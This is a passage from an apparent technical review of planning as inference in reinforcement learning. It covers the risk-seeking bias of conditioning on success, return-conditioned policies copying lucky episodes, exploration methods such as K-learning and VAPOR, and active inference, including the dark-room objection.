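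Planning again after every step doesn't solve this. The robot never enters the lift because its first comparison leaves out its ability to see the floor number once upstairs and turn the right way. Nuijten and colleagues describe the same problem with two routes to a goal, and propose inferring actions jointly with the states in which the agent takes them. The value of the first action then includes all the ways the agent would later react to chance events. Wu and Khardon, by contrast, restrict their analysis to plans whose actions don't depend on the state, and say that this covers most earlier work on planning as inference.

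Conditioning on success makes an agent overvalue actions whose benefit depends on luck. Committing to a fixed plan instead makes it undervalue actions whose benefit depends on a later response. Marginal MAP at κ = 1 can lead to both mistakes in the same problem.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a small environment to show the disadvantage of fixed plans. An agent moves among six locations, one of which is the goal, and can turn a knob with settings from 0 to 5. At setting 5, it can move exactly where it wants from anywhere outside the goal, but the right move depends on its location. The agent starts at the goal, and its first step takes it to another location at random, so it can't know in advance which move will lead back. At setting 0, any ordinary move from outside the goal leads to the goal. Being at the goal on the last of seven time steps is worth 1 if the knob is at 5 and 0.33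 if it is lower.

Their algorithm, value belief propagation, approximates planning inference with a modified form of belief propagation. The algorithm left the knob at 5, waited until the end and then jumped to the goal for the full reward of 1. A planner based on marginal MAP used its first five actions to turn the knob down and received 0.33, even though it replanned at every step. A perfect MAP agent would average about 0.13.

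They also generated 5,000 random problems with four time steps and varying amounts of randomness, small enough to solve exactly. When randomness was high, value belief propagation chose better actions than exact marginal MAP, even though it is an approximation. When randomness was low, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better. Each problem had a single all-or-nothing reward at the end, so E[exp(κR)] depended only on the probability of reaching it, and a risk-seeking planner would rank policies in the same order as a risk-neutral one. The experiment therefore supports planning with policies but does not test whether planning inference avoids bad gambles.

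On the sixty competition problems that Wu and Khardon had used, the new algorithm was competitive in the four almost deterministic domains. In the other two, it clearly outperformed the marginal MAP planner, whose approach had been the runner-up in a 2018 competition. Those two domains scored only 0.18 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 (deterministic) to 1 (completely random), so the problems didn't cover the high levels of randomness where the method had its largest advantage.

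Nuijten and colleagues tested the change of entropy term separately, with mixed results. In a grid world where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, it raised the success rate from 4% to 89% over 100 episodes. That task is mostly a test of navigating with a limited view, so the gain is little evidence about gambling. In a variant of the knob environment, the goal was in one of two places, and the agent could learn which by visiting a cue. A correct guess scored 1, a wrong one −1, and a safe refuge 0.33. Neither the agent using marginal inference nor the one using the planning entropy term visited the cue. The first always took refuge and averaged 0.33, while the second took refuge in only 64% of episodes and averaged 0.18.

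Nuijten and colleagues describe the corrected objective as essentially maximising expected reward, but under Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' formula, this is true only as κ approaches zero. At κ = 1, an even gamble between 1 and −1 has a value of ln(½e + ½e^−1) = 0.43, which is more than the refuge offers. That may be why the corrected agent gambled. Marginal inference may have led the agent to choose the refuge because every action there has the same result, so the agent can collect the bonus for random actions without losing any reward.

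### Policies that copy lucky episodes

The same error occurs in a popular way of learning from recorded behaviour, even though it involves no explicit optimality variable. Return-conditioned learning trains a model to predict each action from the current state and the total reward, or return, that the episode went on to achieve. To act, the user asks the model for the actions that go with a high return. The Decision Transformer, which uses the architecture of large language models, is the best-known example. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data the result is Bayes' rule:

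π(a | s) = β(a | s) × P(return | s, a) / P(return | s),

where β is the policy that produced the recordings. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same weighting for several returns at once, and notes that it favours the actions that led to the target.

If the recordings contain the safe and risky actions equally often, asking for a return of 3 makes the agent take the risky action every time, since the safe one never produces a 3. Asking for a return of 1 makes it take the safe action. The user therefore has to know which returns an agent can achieve reliably, because asking for the wrong one makes the agent perform badly.

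Even a reachable target can be a trap if gambles sometimes hit it too. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an environment with three equally common actions. One always returns 1, and the others are gambles. One of the gambles returns 1 half of the time but has a mean of −2.5. Among recorded episodes with a return of 1, two-thirds contain the reliable action and one-third contain this gamble. A policy that copies them averages

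⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17,

although it asked for 1 and could have had it every time. More data doesn't help, because the selected episodes leave out all the occasions on which the same gamble lost.

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this kind of policy reliably achieves a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. Levine imposes this condition by fixing the dynamics. It holds automatically in deterministic environments. Paster and colleagues point out that most standard tests, such as simulated locomotion and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so, which is why the problem did not show up in them.

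A small amount of chance is enough to cause a large loss. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the expected shortfall from the requested return by

ε(1/ρ + 2)T²,

where ε is the largest probability that a step departs from its usual result, ρ is the share of recorded episodes that reach the target and T is the number of steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the target falls as the agent collects them. The term 1/ρ makes rare successes dangerous. Suppose one action always returns 0.99 and another returns 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. If both are equally common in the data, an agent that asks for 1 always takes the second action and averages 0.01.

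Asking for 0.99 would fix that case, but other cases have no good target. Suppose a good action succeeds 99% of the time but appears in only 1% of the recordings, while a bad action succeeds 1% of the time and appears in the other 99%. The two actions then appear equally often in the successful episodes. A policy that copies those episodes succeeds half of the time, when it could succeed 99% of the time. The only other return in the data is failure, and asking for that would be worse.

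The method does recover the optimal policy when transitions and rewards are deterministic, the target is the best achievable return, and some recorded episodes reach that target. The last condition can be hard to meet. In one deterministic example, the number of episodes needed grows roughly as 10^(T/2).

Paster and colleagues' fix, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average that luck can't distort. A neural network sorts the recorded episodes into groups. Training rewards it for groupings that help predict the agent's actions and penalises it for groupings that help a second network predict the environment's next state. The groups should then reflect what the agent did, not how its gambles turned out. ESPER labels each episode with its group's average return and trains the policy on these labels. In the safe-and-risky example, ideal groups would contain one action each, labelled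 1 for the safe action and −3.5 for the risky one, so asking for the higher label would give the safe action.

They compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that learns the expected return of each action. They tried several target returns for each conditioned method and reported the best average performance, where 1 is the maximum possible:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
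|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random element in the opponent's play | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The figures are averages over three training runs. CQL solves the gambling task because it averages wins and losses before comparing actions, so it needs no separate correction for luck. Its lower scores on the two games suggest that estimating expected returns accurately becomes the harder problem in longer tasks.

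## Does planning by inference handle what the agent does not know?

In the gambles of the previous section, the agent knew the odds. Suppose instead that a machine has two levers. The first always pays 1, and the second pays either 2 or −2. In one version of the machine, an internal coin toss decides the second lever's payoff at every pull. In the other, the manufacturer permanently set the payoff to 2 or −2, with equal probability.

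With a single pull, the two versions are equivalent, and the first lever is better because the second has a mean payoff of 0. With ten pulls in the coin-toss version, the player does best on average by pulling the first lever every time, for a total of 10. In the fixed-payoff version, the player can test the second lever once. If it pays 2, the player keeps pulling it and ends with 20. If it pays −2, the player returns to the first lever and ends with −2 + 9 = 7. The average is 13.5. Uncertainty that observation can remove, as in the fixed-payoff version, is called epistemic, and it gives an agent a reason to explore.

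### Averaging before the exponential

Levine corrected for overrating luck by averaging the rewards before taking the exponential. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that averaging also discards epistemic uncertainty when the agent doesn't know the rewards. In the usual formulation, as they present it, the probability that a course of action is optimal is proportional to exp(β × expected total reward), where β is the inverse temperature and the expectation is over the agent's beliefs.

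The second lever therefore has a weight of e^0 = 1 in both versions of the machine, and the first has a weight of e^β. The agent tries the second lever with probability 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 10. It may still discover the fixed payoff, but only through the same random behaviour that would make it pull the coin-toss lever.

Their simplest counterexample adds decoy actions to the fixed version. Of N actions, one gives a reward of 1, one gives either 2 or −2 (the agent does not know which), and the rest are decoys that give 0.999. With N = 100 and β = 1, the agent first tries the unknown action after about 270 attempts on average. At β = 10, it takes about 2.2 million attempts. This number grows in proportion to N and exponentially in β.

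O'Donoghue and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less reward an agent earns than one that knew the rewards from the start. The best strategy over a long run is to test the unknown action immediately. The regret is then 0 if the action's reward is 2 and 3 if its reward is −2, for an average of 1.5. Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis from the agent's beliefs and acts as though it were true, has an average regret of 2. It puts off the test half of the time, and each delay adds 1 to the regret if the action is good. The regret of soft Q-learning, which uses the formula with expected rewards, grows with N.

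DeepSea is a harder test because it requires a long run of correct choices. The agent starts at the top left of an N × N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is at the bottom right, so the agent must move right every time to reach it. Random moves succeed about once in 2^N episodes, which is about once in a million for 20 rows. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' experiments, Thompson sampling scaled well to large grids and soft Q-learning did not, whether they used tables of values or small neural networks. On a wider set of benchmark tasks, soft Q-learning did markedly worse at exploration. It also did worse on some basic tasks, probably because the temperature that worked best on DeepSea made it act too randomly on them.

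### K-learning

Their repair, K-learning, takes the exponential first and then averages over the agent's beliefs. If Q*(a) is the highest expected return available after action a, then

P(a is optimal) ∝ E[exp(βQ*(a))].

The fixed lever now has a weight of ½e^(2β) + ½e^(−2β). At β = 1 this is 3.76, compared with 2.72 for the first lever, so the agent tries the fixed lever with probability 0.58. At β = 10, the probability is 0.9999. For the coin-toss lever, Q* is the mean payoff, which the agent knows is 0, so the lever's weight stays at 1. K-learning therefore treats the two machines differently.

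The fixed lever's weight has the same form as the weight that made an agent overrate a gamble, but the optimism does less damage here because a single pull corrects it. Pulling a coin-toss lever repeatedly wouldn't change its odds, so an agent that was optimistic about the toss would keep losing.

In larger problems, K-learning replaces the exact average with an upper bound. It adds a bonus of βσ²/(2n) to the expected reward for taking an action in a given state, where σ is a measure of uncertainty and n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. The bonus shrinks as the agent repeats the action there.

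O'Donoghue and colleagues prove a bound on the divergence from the true probabilities of optimality to the agent's policy. This is the mass-covering order, so the policy can't exclude an action that might be optimal. In the counterexample with decoys, K-learning tries the unknown action at the first opportunity with probability 0.94, and its regret is at most 2.2. On DeepSea, it scales about as well as Thompson sampling.

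### A posterior over optimal choices

Knowing how likely each action is to be optimal isn't enough when an agent must make several choices in a row. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) illustrates this with a chain of L states. The last state's reward is fixed at either 1 or −1, and the agent initially considers both equally likely. At every earlier state, the agent can continue for a tiny negative reward or leave for a reward of 0.

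Continuing is optimal in every state if the final reward is 1, and leaving is optimal if it is −1. Each action therefore has a 50% chance of being optimal everywhere. An agent that samples its actions from these probabilities chooses again in each state, so in a chain of 11 states it reaches the end once in 2^10 = 1,024 episodes on average. In almost half of all episodes, it continues at least once and then leaves, which is not optimal under either hypothesis.

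Tarbouriech and colleagues instead define a state and action as jointly optimal at a given step if the optimal policy would reach that state and take that action there. The posterior probability of this event accounts for how the agent arrived. The policy it implies is

π(a | s) = P(a is optimal in s | optimal actions led to s).

This policy continues with probability 0.5 at the start of the chain. In the second state it always continues, because an optimal agent would have reached that state only under the hypothesis with a reward of 1. Thompson sampling is equally consistent because it keeps one sampled hypothesis for a whole episode, and the paper shows that its average visits exactly equal the posterior.

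| Method | Expected episodes to reach the end |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 1 |
| VAPOR | 1 |
| Posterior over states and actions | 2 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| Posterior over actions alone | exponential in L |
| Soft Q-learning | exponential in L |

The soft Q-learning result assumes the agent still has two actions per step after leaving the chain. If it had only one, the entropy bonus would favour staying in the chain, and at a temperature of 1 the agent would reach the end about once in L episodes.

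The exact posterior is intractable in most problems, so VAPOR approximates it by optimisation. Let λ(s, a) be the probability of visiting a state and action at a given step, and σ(s, a) the uncertainty about the reward there. VAPOR chooses the visit probabilities that maximise

Σ λ(s, a) {E[r(s, a)] + σ(s, a) √(−2 ln λ(s, a))},

subject to the way the environment moves between states. At the true posterior, this expression is an upper bound on the expected value of the best policy. For a single pull of the two-lever machine with the fixed payoff, σ is 0 for the first lever and 2 for the second. The formula gives the second lever a probability of 0.44, close to its true 0.5 chance of being the better one. The bonus for uncertainty disappears as σ approaches zero, whereas the entropy bonus in maximum-entropy control continues to reward random actions after the agent has nothing left to learn.

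When the transition probabilities are also unknown, VAPOR uses their averages and adds the uncertainty about them to σ. In small grid worlds, its visits closely resembled the average of 1,000 Thompson samples. It learned faster than K-learning and Thompson sampling on large DeepSea grids. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version for neural networks needed about half as many frames to reach the peak score of an otherwise identical agent, and about two-thirds as many to reach that of an agent with a fixed entropy bonus. The Atari comparisons show the benefit of adding VAPOR to one kind of agent, but do not compare it with other exploration methods.

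### How much should uncertainty count?

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, add a binary variable for uncertainty to the optimality variable. The probability of this variable, p, is the agent's current epistemic uncertainty divided by its maximum. The agent then plans with the reward

(1 − p) × estimated reward + p × epistemic uncertainty.

At maximum uncertainty, the agent ignores its reward estimate and only explores. When p falls to 0.1, the estimate has 90% of the weight. Most earlier methods add a bonus to the full estimate, even when the estimate is unreliable.

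On a standard chain task, EUBRL's average return over 1,000 steps was 3,473, compared with 3,158 for Thompson sampling and 3,465 for VBRB, an earlier method with an uncertainty bonus. EUBRL's lead over VBRB is smaller than the standard errors. On a task with two loops, EUBRL scored 395 and the older method RMAX scored 394. EUBRL's advantage was clearer in larger problems, and one version solved a random variant of DeepSea in every run. Ma and Lee prove that for a broad class of priors, EUBRL's regret is close to the best any algorithm can guarantee over long runs. They also give a two-armed problem where a confidently wrong prior can make EUBRL choose the worse arm indefinitely.

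An agent can also remain uncertain where exploring is of little use. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) considers arms whose average payoffs drift over time and whose individual payoffs are noisy. Both drift and noise increase the agent's uncertainty, but drift gives the agent something new to learn, while noise makes each observation less informative. Piray proves that, for a given level of current uncertainty, the value of exploring an arm never falls as drift increases and never rises as noise increases.

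His method, CAUSE, derives an exploration bonus by conditioning on future success. It uses an S-shaped success probability that levels off below 1, instead of an exponential. The table gives the average regret over 200 steps with four arms.

| | Drift and noise differ between arms | Only noise differs | Only drift differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential success probability | 163.8 | 196.9 | 551.4 |
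| No exploration | 59.5 | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 56.7 | 104.8 | 141.8 |
| CAUSE | 39.2 | 74.0 | 103.3 |

The exponential version does worse than an agent that never explores, but for the opposite reason to soft Q-learning. It averages over the agent's beliefs after taking the exponential, which gives a bonus equal to the variance of those beliefs divided by 1 − γ. With Piray's discount factor of 0.95, the bonus is 20 times the variance, so the agent keeps testing poor arms. The formula also can't distinguish noise in the payoffs from drift, because noise multiplies every success probability by the same factor, which cancels. Taking the average outside the exponential therefore works only with a suitable scale, which K-learning supplies through its choice of β. CAUSE's advantage over simpler rules also depends partly on tuning. With a better multiplier, a bonus proportional to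 the standard deviation of the agent's beliefs matched CAUSE in two of the three settings, but not when only noise differed.

### When expected rewards are enough

The objection doesn't apply to control of a known system. Levine's construction takes the rewards and transition probabilities as given, so an agent using it has no epistemic uncertainty to discard. The same formula can also work well with a learned model once the agent has enough data. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind perform extremely well when exploration isn't the main difficulty and are easy to combine with neural networks.

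An agent that acts at random may collect enough data in an easy problem. On a DeepSea grid with five rows, it reaches the reward about once in 32 episodes, which is frequent enough to learn from. With 50 rows, it reaches the reward about once in 10^15 episodes.

One could also keep the formula and include the agent's beliefs in the state. Testing the fixed lever would then lead to a state in which the agent knows the lever's payoff, and ordinary planning would count the later gains from that knowledge. This is the Bayes-optimal approach, and O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning was already an inference problem in this sense. It is hard to compute because the number of possible future beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps. K-learning and VAPOR use bonuses to avoid searching through those beliefs, while active inference includes information gain in the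 agent's objective.

### The agent's own actions as evidence

A different error can occur when an agent learns to act by predicting what an expert would do. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. Someone records many games, but not what the expert knew, and fits a model to the recordings.

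The model works perfectly as a predictor. Before the expert acts, each box has a 50% chance of containing the prize. If the expert opens box 1, the prize is certainly there. But suppose an agent uses the model to choose a box. It samples box 1 with probability 0.5, then conditions on this action as though the expert had taken it. The agent becomes certain that it will find the prize, although its real chance is still 50%.

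The repair is to treat the agent's action as an intervention, written do(a), which breaks the link from the hidden cause to the action. With θ for the location of the prize,

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the evidence from the choice itself, and keeps the evidence from what the agent then observes. So the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at 0.5 until the agent opens the box.

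When outcomes are uncertain, an agent that conditions on its own actions can become more confident in an action after it fails. Suppose one of two levers pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the expert pulls the better one 90% of the time. The agent pulls lever 1 and wins nothing. Conditioning gives lever 1 a weight of 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 and lever 2 a weight of 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so the agent is now 75% confident that lever 1 is better. Each further failure on lever 1 triples those odds. Intervening leaves out the expert's probabilities, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75 and the agent's confidence falls to 25%.

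Ortega and colleagues tested a similar problem with five arms and an expert who chose the best arm 60% of the time. In two of three sample runs, the agent that conditioned on its actions settled on a wrong arm. When the agent treated its actions as interventions instead, it was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of all three runs. Sampling from the model in this way is equivalent to Thompson sampling, so this change also makes the agent explore.

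The correct calculation depends on what causes what. If someone put the prize in whichever box the agent chose, the choice would determine where the prize was. If the agent could see the prize before choosing, conditioning and intervening would give the same prediction. The error can therefore be small in practice when the agent's observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

Recordings alone generally can't teach an agent the repaired policy, because once the agent chooses differently from the recorded expert, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the agent act during training, asking the expert what they would have done at each point, and training the agent to match those answers. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

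In Wentworth's account of optimisation as compression, the model of outcomes can either condition on the agent's choice, as evidential decision theory requires, or treat the choice as an intervention, as causal decision theory requires. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the frog −1, and walking away 0.5. Conditioning on the choice in the expert model gives either box a value of 1, so the agent opens one. Intervening gives each box a value of 0, so the agent walks away. An evidential decision theorist could also walk away by using a model of the agent's own choices, because those choices carry no information about where the prize is.

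## How does active inference use one model for beliefs and preferences?

Control as inference gives an agent a model of the world and a separate reward. Karl Friston proposed active inference, which drops the reward and represents preferences as prior expectations inside the generative model. An agent that prefers warmth therefore expects to observe warmth. If it observes cold, it can reduce its surprise by changing its beliefs or by changing the temperature.

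Applied to behaviour, the free energy principle is the proposal that action minimises free energy just as perception does. At the weather station, changing beliefs about the air mass could lower the free energy only as far as the surprise of the cool day itself, and only warmer air could have reduced that surprise. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, also distinguish perception, which changes an agent's predictions, from action, which changes its sensory input. They add a slower process, in which evolution or development changes the model.

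### A room at 17 degrees

Suppose a controller prefers a room temperature of 21 degrees and its thermometer reads 17. Its prior for the temperature is a bell curve centred on 21 with variance σ_p², and the thermometer's errors have mean 0 and variance σ_o². If the controller's belief is a bell curve of fixed width centred on μ, and o is the reading, the free energy is, apart from a constant,

F = (o − μ)² / (2σ_o²) + (μ − 21)² / (2σ_p²).

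The first term penalises a belief that differs from the reading, and the second penalises one that differs from the preference. With both variances at 1, F is 8 at μ = 17 and μ = 21. Its minimum is 4, at μ = 19, so perception produces a belief of 19 degrees.

The reading is still below the belief, and the error o − μ is −2. Changing the belief further cannot lower F, but changing the reading can. The slope of F with respect to o is (o − μ) / σ_o² = −2, so F falls as the reading rises, and the controller turns on the boiler. When the room reaches 18 degrees, the belief moves to 19.5 and the error shrinks to −1.5. Heating stops when the reading, the belief and the preferred temperature are all 21.

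The next table keeps the thermometer's variance at 1 and changes the prior's. The last column adds a fuel penalty of 0.5 per degree to the free energy.

| Prior variance | Belief at a reading of 17 | Error | Final temperature with free fuel | Final temperature with costly fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 (vague) | 17.04 | −0.04 | 21 | 17 |
| 1 | 19 | −2 | 21 | 20 |
| 1/99 (very precise) | 20.96 | −3.96 | 21 | 20.5 |

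A vague prior leaves the controller's belief almost accurate and produces almost no drive to act. The drive to heat is strongest when the prior is very precise, which puts the belief close to 21 degrees even though the room is colder. The prior's precision, 1/σ_p², has the same role as α in Wentworth's rule, because it sets how much weight the preference gets relative to other objectives.

The agent therefore acts because its belief is temporarily wrong. If perception were accurate and μ were 17, the reading would match the belief and action would have no error to remove. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark accept this in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) and describe beliefs as a mixture of prior optimism and sensory evidence. They consider the optimism necessary because an agent has to expect a good outcome before it can bring it about.

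An ordinary thermostat gets the same result without the false belief. It subtracts the reading from the target and heats in proportion to the gap, which here is 4 degrees. With a gain of one half, it responds exactly as the controller does in the middle row of the table. The false belief can also do harm if the agent uses it for anything else. If the reading fell to 0 degrees, the controller with equal variances would believe that the room was at 10.5 and would fail to detect the risk of frozen pipes.

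### Bias in the model or a separate success variable

Control as inference avoids the false belief by adding the optimality variable to an accurate model. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, write both approaches as variational inference and compare them term by term. Let p̃(o) be the biased prior over observations, which they build from rewards, and assume that the agent can't alter the dynamics except through its actions. The two approaches then minimise

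control as inference: −E[r(s, a)] + KL(policy || action prior) − E[ln p(o | s)]

active inference: −E[ln p̃(o)] + KL(policy || action prior) − information gain.

The first terms both stand for value, and a prior proportional to e^r makes them equal, apart from a constant, when the reward depends only on observations. The middle terms are identical, and both disappear if the agent chooses a fixed plan instead of a policy. Only the last terms differ. In control as inference, the last term measures ambiguity, or how unpredictable observations remain when the state is known, and appears only when the agent can't see the state directly. In active inference, it is information gain, the expected change in the agent's beliefs about the state when it makes the observation.

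Information gain enters because of where the preference goes. Active inference builds its joint distribution as p̃(o) × p(s | o), which combines a biased prior over observations with an accurate rule for inferring states from them. With q(s) for the agent's prediction of the state, the average of ln q(s) − ln p(s | o) is minus the information gain. If the bias is in the likelihood instead, the joint distribution is p̃(o | s) × p(s). The average of ln q(s) − ln p(s) is then zero when the agent predicts states with its own model, and no information gain remains. (In explaining this, the paper prints the ratio in Bayes' rule upside down, but the objectives are unaffected.)

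For example, suppose an agent can look at one of three displays: a lamp that is always on, a dial that shows which of two equally likely states the boiler is in, or a screen that shows the result of a coin toss. The agent has no preference about what any of them shows.

| Last term in the objective | Lamp | Dial | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control as inference: ambiguity | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Active inference: minus information gain | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |

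Active inference favours the dial. Control as inference rates the lamp and the dial equally, unless knowing the boiler's state helps the agent earn a reward later and its planning takes this into account. Control as inference also avoids the coin toss. Active inference does include ambiguity, although Millidge and colleagues describe it as absent. It is part of the information gain, which equals the entropy of the observations minus the ambiguity. For the coin toss, the entropy and the ambiguity are both 0.69, so the information gain is zero.

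When states are partly hidden, active inference with a biased likelihood is exactly equivalent to control as inference with fully visible states. This version of active inference uses observations to encode the agent's preferences, so no part of the model describes the actual sensor readings. Control as inference encodes preferences in a separate success variable and keeps an accurate model of the sensors.

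### Past readings and desired readings

Imohiosen and colleagues bring the two approaches together by giving past and future observations different roles. Again treating costs as Gaussian observations, they put the readings that the agent has already taken and the readings it wants into a single series,

y_0, …, y_{τ−1}, z_τ, …, z_{T−1},

where τ is the present. The free energy of the whole series is a sum over past steps, which amounts to estimating states, plus a sum over future steps, which amounts to optimal control. At τ, the observation model switches from the real noise of the sensors to a variance that represents the cost of missing the target. On this account, active inference is control as inference with hidden states and with costs that depend on observations. The optimality variable is only a way to allow other kinds of cost.

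Assigning the preference to a future time makes the false belief smaller but does not always remove it. Suppose the thermometer reads 17, the next reading should be 21, and the controller can adjust the temperature once by an unknown amount u with mean 0. If the measurement error, the adjustment and the final deviation from 21 all have variance 1, inferring the current temperature and the adjustment together spreads the 4-degree gap evenly over the three. The controller then infers that the room is at 18.33 now and chooses u = 1.33. With a thermometer variance of 0.01, it infers 17.02 and chooses 1.99. It could also estimate the current temperature x from the readings so far, which gives 17, and then apply the inferred rule u = (21 − x) / 2, which gives 2. Imohiosen and colleagues demonstrated their method with little noise, and the result matched the standard optimal controller.

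Their derivation treats the desired readings as data, so the agent never considers which readings it might get or what it would learn from them. As a result, the information gain term that Millidge and colleagues found does not appear. The equivalence covers one version of active inference, which lacks the term that most clearly separates active inference from control as inference.

### One free energy or several

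Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, trace such differences to the choice of how to combine the agent's model with its preferred distribution, which variational inference leaves open. Variational free energy measures how far a trial distribution q is from a reference function. In perception, the reference is the agent's model with the actual observation filled in. For action, the reference must also include the preferred distribution.

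The simplest method is to draw a goal from the preferred distribution and infer which action leads to it, but this ignores how likely the agent is to reach the goal. Suppose the owner gives 21 degrees a preferred probability of 0.9 and 20 degrees 0.1. The normal boiler setting always produces 20 degrees. Overloading the boiler produces 21 degrees 1% of the time and otherwise breaks it, an outcome with a preferred probability of zero. If the two settings are equally probable beforehand, an agent that draws its goal first overloads the boiler 90% of the time. If the agent instead conditions on success, it multiplies each outcome's preferred probability by the chance that the action produces it. Overloading scores 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the normal setting scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the agent overloads the boiler about 8% of the time.

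In 2018, Schwöbel and colleagues multiplied the preferred distribution directly into the model. Gottwald and Braun show that this is a special case of control as inference in which an outcome's probability of success is its probability under the preferred distribution.

The more popular formulation, which Friston and his collaborators developed, instead gives each action a prior probability based on its expected free energy. That score depends on the agent's predictions, which are part of q, so the reference changes as the agent fits q to it. In practice, researchers ignore this dependence and have the agent minimise one free energy over states for each action, then another over actions. Gottwald and Braun conclude that either this procedure is an approximation or perception and action do not minimise a single free energy. In their grid-world simulations, agents that included the dependence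 behaved very differently from agents that ignored it.

The objection does not apply to the controller in the cold room, where updating the belief and running the boiler both lower the same F. That controller responds to a reading it already has. An agent that plans has to score future readings, and the variants differ in how they do this. Even where a single function exists, Gottwald and Braun find this unsurprising, since a probability model that includes both actions and hidden states naturally gives a free energy for both.

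### Does an agent need to know its own actions?

The controller in the cold room turns on the heat because its temperature reading differs from the one it predicts, and it keeps no record of what the boiler has done. Planning agents usually keep a record of their actions. In motor control, the corresponding idea is the efference copy, a signal that gives the brain information about the commands it has sent to the muscles. Some active inference researchers assume that animals, including humans, neither have nor need this explicit information.

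*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) uses simulations to compare agents that know their past actions with agents that don't. Those that know only have to plan ahead, while the others must infer from their observations which sequence of actions they have been following, and then decide whether to continue with it. Suppose a controller assigns equal probability to having been heating or idling. If the temperature rises in 90% of hours with heating and 20% without, then after a rise, the probability that it has been heating is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

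In two navigation tasks, agents that had to infer their own actions performed comparably to agents that knew them, despite what the paper describes as a severe disadvantage. Knowing one's own actions is therefore not essential for this kind of planning. But the tasks were simple and took place in a small grid, where an agent can infer a lot about how it moved from its position. Knowing its past actions would matter more if several actions had the same immediate effect but different delayed effects.

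The paper's definition of an agent also lists the preferred distribution separately from the generative model. The agent learns from observations how states change and what they look like, while the preferred distribution stays fixed. This kind of active inference agent therefore formally represents forecasts and preferences separately, unlike the heating controller, whose prior for the present temperature serves as both.

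### The dark-room objection

Animals explore and play, but if organisms minimise surprise, they should look for a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing surprising happens in it. *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) defines the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it only minimised its prediction errors.

Friston, Thornton and Clark wrote their 2012 paper as a conversation, in which Thornton, an information theorist, presents the objection as a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often sensations occur, the dark room is the best place to be. If it depends on the agent's interpretation of the world, every behaviour will be unsurprising under some interpretation, and the theory is true by definition.

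Friston replies that surprise always depends on a model. A dark room minimises H(s), the entropy of the sensations, whereas organisms minimise H(s | m), a cross-entropy that measures the average surprise of the sensations when model m supplies the probabilities. An animal whose model predicts a rich, changing environment finds darkness surprising and leaves. Animals that live in caves stay because their models predict caves.

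The reply works only if the model covers long enough stretches of time. Suppose a person normally spends eight hours of each day in a dark bedroom and four hours in each of four other places. If the model contains only the probability of being in each place in a given hour, an hour in the bedroom has a surprise of −ln(1/3) = 1.10, and an hour anywhere else has 1.79. A normal day averages 1.56 per hour, so the person would minimise surprise by never leaving the bedroom. The evidence objective made the heating controller collapse onto the most probable outcome in the same way. If an outcome is a whole day instead, and the model gives a usual day a probability of 0.1 and a day of total darkness 0.001, the surprises are 2.3 and 6.9, so the person gets up. Friston does say that the models must themselves include wandering from one sensory state to another.

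In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) doubt that the reply explains anything. Following the philosopher Colin Klein, they note that hunger would not drive a pure surprise minimiser out of the room, because someone lying there can predict quite accurately that they will get hungrier and then die. An expectation such as "I don't stay in dark rooms" does produce the right behaviour, but a similar expectation could explain dancing, giving to charity or anything else people do. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky answered that "reinforcement" explains nothing if it applies to every possible action.

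They also ask why an agent should act when it could change its prediction instead. A thirsty person can remove the prediction error by drinking or by no longer expecting to drink, and changing the expectation is often easier. Assuming that the prediction can't be revised doesn't fit people who fast or go on hunger strike.

### Optimism, curiosity and their limits

In one of two replies, Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that precision determines whether an agent acts to fulfil an expectation or revises it, as in the heating table. The agent keeps a precise expectation despite contrary evidence and acts on it, but revises a vague one to fit the evidence. In a hunger striker, social or political expectations have temporarily become more precise than the body's expectation of food. A child who thinks of herself as brilliant at maths but keeps getting poor results may lower her expectation, which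 turns a goal into a belief.

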